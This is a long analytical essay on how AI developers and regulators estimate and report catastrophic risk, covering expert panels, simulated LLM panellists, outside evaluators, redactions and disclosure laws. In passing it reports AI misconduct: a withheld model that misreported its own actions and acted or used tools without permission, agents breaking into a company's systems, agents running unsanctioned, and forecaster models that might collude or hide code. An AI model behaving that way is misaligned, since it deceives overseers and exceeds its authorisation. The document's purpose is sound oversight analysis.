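In late 2025, 272 experts from many countries took part in a much larger Delphi study. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked them to rate 24 kinds of risk in three rounds. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming organisations carried on as usual and once assuming organisations took practical steps to reduce the risk.

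The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if things carried on as usual. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%. If practical steps were taken, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

These figures are averages of the experts' beliefs. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures are not calibrated frequencies and that 10% is not an objective threshold. The 95% interval around the highest figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not how much the experts disagreed. If about 100 experts rated this risk, an interval that wide would mean their answers had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points.

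The definition of catastrophe probably raised the estimates, because it included a financial loss of more than $100 billion or severe damage to institutions, as well as more than a million deaths. Anterola and colleagues put the cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, so if AI raised it by a little over a fifth in one year, the loss would count as catastrophic. An expert thinking of money could therefore give 20% and one thinking of deaths 1%, even if they agreed completely about the future.

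The study also illustrates the effect of asking about many risks one by one. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The total the experts had in mind was lower because the risks overlap. For example, an AI-assisted biological attack could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. The experts might have given a very different figure if asked for the total directly.

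A developer can use such a study to decide which risks deserve attention but not whether to release a model, because the experts were judging the whole industry over five years. One release might add a tiny or a large part of the 21.5%.

### Language models as panellists

Human panels are slow, which is one reason Lorenz and Fritz built their panels of simulated experts from copies of a language model. In the cybersecurity version, the five experts are a specialist in defending networks, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat analyst and a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate with reasons, another copy of the model summarises the answers without names, and the five then revise their estimates. Once someone has written the question and collected the evidence, the process can run without people.

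Lorenz and Fritz tested these panels on questions with known answers. They also repeated three studies that had used human panellists and compared the results.

In the first, the Cybench pilot, GPT-5.1's answers differed from group A's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than group A, differing by 12.8 points. GPT-5.1 therefore agreed with group A but not with the other group. Nobody knows which group was right, and agreement with experts is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the experts are accurate.

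In the ransomware study, the models' estimates were close to the human median for most probabilities but not for numbers such as how many criminals would attack. Their estimates of ransom size were also much lower, and Lorenz and Fritz found out why by reading the models' reasoning. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and the ransom they pay is $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two to get $165,000 per attack, but the question was about the amount that paying victims hand over. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. A developer could use models this way to find ambiguous questions before putting them to people.

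The third study compared estimates of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The models' median estimate for 2050 under strong warming was about 65 millimetres, and the human experts' was 120. The estimates differed least close to known baselines and most for distant or extreme cases.

The five simulated experts are also less varied than they look. In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4. Close agreement among the five personas is therefore weaker evidence than close agreement among five independent experts. Lorenz and Fritz advise looking at the first-round spread and the disagreement between models.

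People and models both learn from published reports, so they may make the same mistakes. A developer that uses its own model as a panellist also faces a conflict that human panels do not have. If it wants to know whether its models deceive people, it should not rely on one of them for the answer.

Models can update their estimates much faster than human panels when evidence changes. When Lorenz and Fritz added newer observations of the ice sheets to the briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. Repeating a human panel would have taken months. A developer could rerun a simulated panel whenever a new test result arrives, and reconvene the human experts if the estimate changes a lot.

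### Time, cost and knowledge of the model

A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz, and specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A study of five American nuclear power plants needed several hundred experts and took years. IDEA is quicker, and the guide allows two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the questions. The reef study took five weeks by email, and its organisers thought a two-day workshop could have done the same work.

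Anthropic released or previewed major models in February, April and June 2026, so a process that took several months would often finish after the next model was out. A panel that prepares its estimates in advance avoids this problem if someone keeps them updated. In the final weeks before release, a developer could hold a half-day session on the few questions that new test results have reopened. This would allow more time per question than the 15 minutes in the Cybench pilot, which its researchers considered too short.

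Employees may have used an unreleased model for weeks, so they often know more than outsiders about how it fails and which safeguards are switched on. But most of the steps between a model and a catastrophe do not depend on details that only the developer knows. Experts on terrorism can estimate how many groups would attempt a biological attack, and police investigators can estimate how often criminals pay for better tools. A developer can give each group the questions it is best placed to answer, and ask both employees and outsiders how far the model's test scores would carry over to real use.

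In *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, a forum discussion, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive wrote that the institute had assessed risks and safeguards for AI in biology and cybersecurity, and that superforecasters and specialists had tended to agree on these topics. The institute had completed private research on cybersecurity and planned to publish some of it. No leading developer appears to have published a release decision based on a full IDEA or Delphi panel.

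### Comparing a structured method with a staff survey

Nobody appears to have tested whether a structured panel gives better estimates about AI models than an ordinary staff survey. A developer could find out by using both before each release to answer the same near-term questions, such as how the model will score on a test it has not taken.

The developer would randomly assign staff to one of three groups. The first would fill in a normal questionnaire once. The second would fill it in twice, a week apart, without seeing anyone else's answers. The third would follow the full IDEA procedure. All three would give estimates as numbers with 80% ranges, so that their answers had the same format.

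The reef study lacked a group like the second one. If the IDEA group did better than the first group but no better than the second, the developer could skip the discussion and ask people twice. If the IDEA group did better than both, the developer would have evidence that the discussion was worth the extra time.

If the ordinary survey's combined ranges contained the truth 65% of the time and the IDEA group's 80% of the time, the developer would need about 135 questions for the test to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. With 20 questions per release and six releases a year, collecting them would take a little over a year. Several developers could reach that number sooner by using the same design and sharing their scores.

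The developer should also compare the widths of the ranges and the errors in the best guesses, because the IDEA group's ranges could contain the truth more often just by being wider. It should record how many staff hours each method took. If the IDEA group needed ten times as many hours to reduce the average error by 2%, the developer would do better to spend that time on more tests of the model.

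## Who makes the estimate, who records it and who sees it

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing the seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from NASA's managers. At 1 in 100,000, Feynman noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

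NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and on Columbia in 2003. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

The engineers' jobs depended on the shuttle as much as the managers' did, yet their estimates were roughly right, so a stake in the outcome doesn't make an estimate worthless. Feynman suggested that the managers either wanted to reassure the government so that it kept paying, or sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. If managers understate the risk on purpose, an organisation needs estimates from people who don't depend on the launch, but if they don't know what their engineers think, it needs a way to get the engineers' numbers to them.

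AI developers may have both problems. The people who know an unreleased model best usually work for the company that wants to sell it, and many of them own shares in that company.

### Personal estimates and official ratings

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". In a follow-up he rated the risk from current models "low" and said he was worried that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arise once AI systems improve their own successors.

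Both statements can be true because the 10% covers anything that any developer might build over ten years, while "low" covers models that already exist. Someone could consistently put the chance of extinction at 0.01% from today's models and 12% from later ones.

The two questions still overlap. If today's models help researchers build more dangerous ones sooner, part of the ten-year risk comes from today's models. For example, using a model inside the company might raise the ten-year risk from 12% to 12.3%. An assessment of what the model itself could do would leave out the extra 0.3 points, even though they exceed the 0.2% threshold in the earlier examples. Anthropic covers part of this by rating automated research as a separate threat.

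The official reports don't state what probability Anthropic's assessors mean by "low", how far they disagree, or how much the company's own plans add to the risk over ten years. Anthropic's share prospectus doesn't provide this information either. According to UNN's *Anthropic warned that AI could pose "existential risks to humanity"*, which relays a Reuters report, the prospectus has about 80 pages of risk factors, including catastrophic and existential risks, and 48 pages on the business itself. A company that sells shares has a legal reason to mention every serious risk but much less reason to estimate how likely each one is.

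Some employees say that their colleagues are more worried in private than in public. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing advanced models, claimed that concern generally rises with seniority. Neither published a survey, and people who speak up or resign may not be typical of employees.

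Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the companies' expected share sales. A company might gain by making its future technology sound frighteningly powerful and its current product sound safe. If so, its financial interest would raise its estimate of harm from future technology and lower its estimate for the current product, so readers couldn't correct for the bias by adjusting every company figure in the same direction.

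An official report may reveal little about its author's own view, as David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI shows. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch. When he left, he wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", as Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Mowshowitz added that Robinson was mostly worried about ordinary harms, not extinction.

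### Outside reviewers and the power to withhold

Outside evaluators have less to gain from a release, but until recently developers could decide whether the public saw the evaluators' findings. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed publication of METR's October review. It didn't, but the possibility of a veto makes it harder to interpret the reviews that do appear. If evaluators wrote ten reviews, four of them critical, and developers vetoed two of the critical ones, readers would see eight reviews and think that a quarter were critical, when the true share was 40%.

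METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) resulted from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report, but each could redact its private information or silently leave the pilot before approving the use of that information. METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

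METR also admitted that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims about companies when these were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It needs good relations with the companies to keep its access, so it has a stake too, though a different one from the developers'. It doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that companies give it free use of their models. Mother Jones reported that one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during METR's autumn work there. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone who receives such an offer to withdraw from the project.

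For its November reports on Anthropic, METR could disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on it, and Zvi noted that the missing material included the analysis of what might slow progress down. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this would make METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to verify. In his statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was warning about.

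His argument is plausible, but readers still have to trust Anthropic's choice of what to remove. A regulator or a second evaluator could read the unredacted evidence and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusion. That would give readers a second opinion without revealing the redacted material to competing companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, with company hardware and office space. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these in public without revealing what was removed, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

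OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table shows what the evaluators at both companies examine and a main limit on each.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
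| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | Only pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
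| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also publishes |

Critics said these terms fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet.

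An estimate of risk can depend heavily on who chooses the people an evaluator interviews. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 safety researchers think a model is too dangerous to release. An evaluator who interviews ten researchers at random has about a 90% chance of meeting at least one of them. If the company picks the ten, that chance can be zero. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports a partial protection. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so Apollo can tell readers how it found the people it interviewed.

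Funding can also make an evaluator less independent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to assess it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. An evaluator with that much business at stake might soften a finding without being asked. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic listed independence among an evaluator's qualifications, which rules out holding Anthropic shares.

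### Legal duties to record an estimate

The European Union's code of practice requires the developers that sign it to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate", a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of percentages. Developers must put the results in a report to the European Commission's AI Office before release and keep their documentation for at least ten years. They publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk.

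The code also asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) criticise it for not defining the word, and propose a classification of the kinds of access an evaluator might have. A definition would help with estimates as well as tests, since it could include the right to see what assessors wrote down before the company settled on its rating.

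California's SB 53 relies more on publication. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use. The developer may redact trade secrets and security information, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

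SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could use that rule against a company that reported 0.1% after its own staff had calculated 2%. It would be much harder to prove that "low" was false, so the rule gives companies another reason to prefer undefined words to numbers.

Neither text requires a developer to publish how widely its assessors disagreed. Under either, a company could collect twenty estimates ranging from 0.01% to 5%, settle on "low" and publish only that word.

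### The launch that OpenAI dropped

A developer can also reveal something about its judgement by cancelling a launch. In late September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the reasons in an interview reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, since it was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

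Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, according to LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns*. OpenAI gave no probability of harm or figure for the bar with this explanation. It had found the new model worse than the old one in two respects, which it could do without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

Comparing the new model with the old one may have been enough for this decision. A company whose current model is acceptable can reject a successor that behaves worse. Comparison is less useful when the new model behaves better but is much more capable, because its rarer mistakes could do more damage.

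OpenAI announced its decision to hold the model back the day before its annual developer conference, where it often launches products. Because it had a commercial reason to release the model, it probably had real doubts, which makes its judgement more credible than a reassuring one would be. However, a model that misreports its own work would also have annoyed customers. Outsiders still can't tell how close the decision was. If OpenAI had published its measure of deception for both models and the level it would accept, they could check whether it applies the same standard to the next model.

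### Written estimates before discussion

In a memoir, Feynman described asking three engineers and their manager each to write down the chance that an engine failure would cut a flight short. The engineers wrote the equivalent of 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, and that NASA judged reliability from past experience, quality control and engineering judgement. When Feynman pressed him, he said 1 in 100,000. If the four had talked first, the engineers might never have shared their estimates.

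An AI developer could ask every assessor to write a probability and a few lines of reasoning before the first meeting on a release. Panels that follow the IDEA procedure already begin with private answers. The developer would need to keep those first answers and give a copy to someone outside the team that wants to launch.

Lawyers have a strong objection to written estimates, because a memo that puts the chance of a disaster at 3% could become evidence against the company if anything went wrong. The concern is realistic, because California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" of the company's systems, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. Staff who expect a court to read their estimates may write lower ones, or share their real ones by phone instead. A law could protect good-faith estimates from use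 in lawsuits, but it would also protect a company that had read a high estimate and ignored it. A narrower rule could protect the assessors from liability while leaving the company responsible for its decision.

### Anonymous answers

Staff may be more candid if their estimates are anonymous. Anthropic could also test Coxon and Marks's claim that senior staff are more worried by anonymously polling its employees on the probability of extinction within ten years and grouping the answers by seniority.

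Anonymity causes bigger problems when the answers matter more. In a team of eight, colleagues can often guess who wrote a long objection. The company also can't go back to people to clear up misunderstandings, as Anthropic did with five respondents to its Opus 4.6 survey. One person can also shift the result on purpose. If nineteen people write 0.1% and one writes 50%, the mean is about 2.6% and the median is 0.1%. With an anonymous form, the company can't find out whether that person knows something the others have missed or wants to stop the release whatever the risk.

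If forecasters are anonymous, the company can't ask them questions or track their accuracy. An outside body could solve both problems by keeping a list that matches names to code numbers. The company could then see, for example, that "assessor 14" had estimated 50% and had done well on the last thirty forecasts, and could send assessor 14 a question through the outside body. The staff would have to trust that body not to reveal the list.

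### Passing dissent to the decision makers

On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued that the cold could stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. The company first recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). Its managers then conferred among themselves and reversed the recommendation. The commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition.

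A developer could prevent this by attaching dissenting estimates, in the dissenters' own words, to the document that its officers sign. SB 53 has a weaker version of this, requiring large developers to let certain safety staff report serious dangers anonymously inside the company and to share these reports with officers and directors at least every three months. A model can be on sale for most of those three months before a director reads the warning. METR has also proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, so that dissenters could share their views outside the company.

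The drawback of this remedy is that dissent may become routine. If thirty people review each model and each has an independent 10% chance of objecting to a safe one, about 96% of safe releases will draw at least one objection. Officers would soon learn to sign despite objections. They could learn more from the number of objections, because only about one safe release in 500 would draw nine or more. They would still need to read the reasons, since an engineer who has found a flaw may be the only person who has looked there.

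Officers may also read the dissent and launch anyway. They have the largest stake, and no procedure for passing on estimates can change that. Such a procedure can only remove the excuse that nobody told them and leave a record for the board or a court.

### Forecasts by models with inside access

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that AI models make the estimate instead of employees. A government agency or an outside body would run the models, which could read every leading developer's code, training records and research notes. Each model would forecast the probability of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months. If the forecasts rose above a set level, regulators would pause development until the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

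Abaluck specifies each question as precisely as a betting contract. One example is the chance that, if OpenAI releases a future model before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards, access to that model will be a substantial cause of an incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029. The models would also forecast frequent events, such as release dates and test scores, so that the agency could grade their accuracy.

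The models would have no shares or careers to protect, and could update their estimates daily. However, Abaluck's analysis of a public forecasting benchmark found that the best language models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than superforecasters. Inside information might close the gap, so he wants the agency to compare the models' forecasts with people's first.

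Researchers have some experience of using AI to interpret a developer's internal records. When METR and another non-profit investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, there was so much material that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An overconfident AI forecaster with access to all of a developer's records could be worse than a careful outsider, because regulators would be inclined to believe it.

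The forecasting models could also have a stake in the estimate, since a model might shield a system built by the same company or collude with the system it was judging. Abaluck suggests using models from several developers and not telling companies which models are assessing their systems. Anthropic included a review by Claude in its August assessment of misalignment risk. Such a review may catch errors of reasoning, but it can't be independent evidence about whether Claude hides its intentions.

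Developers might hide records from the forecasters, so Abaluck proposes audits, fines and, for deliberate concealment, criminal penalties. He doubts that anyone could entirely prevent an advanced model from hiding code on its own. To protect trade secrets, the forecasters would run on isolated computers and release only probabilities, while their explanations would be sealed for regulators. The public might learn, for example, that the risk had risen from 1% to 4%, but not why. They would have to trust the forecast, just as readers of METR's redacted report have to trust METR.

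Abaluck suggests combining several dangers into one headline figure by taking the largest probability, but this can also understate the overall risk. If three dangers each had a 4% chance, the headline figure would be 4%, although the chance of at least one occurring could be as high as 12%.
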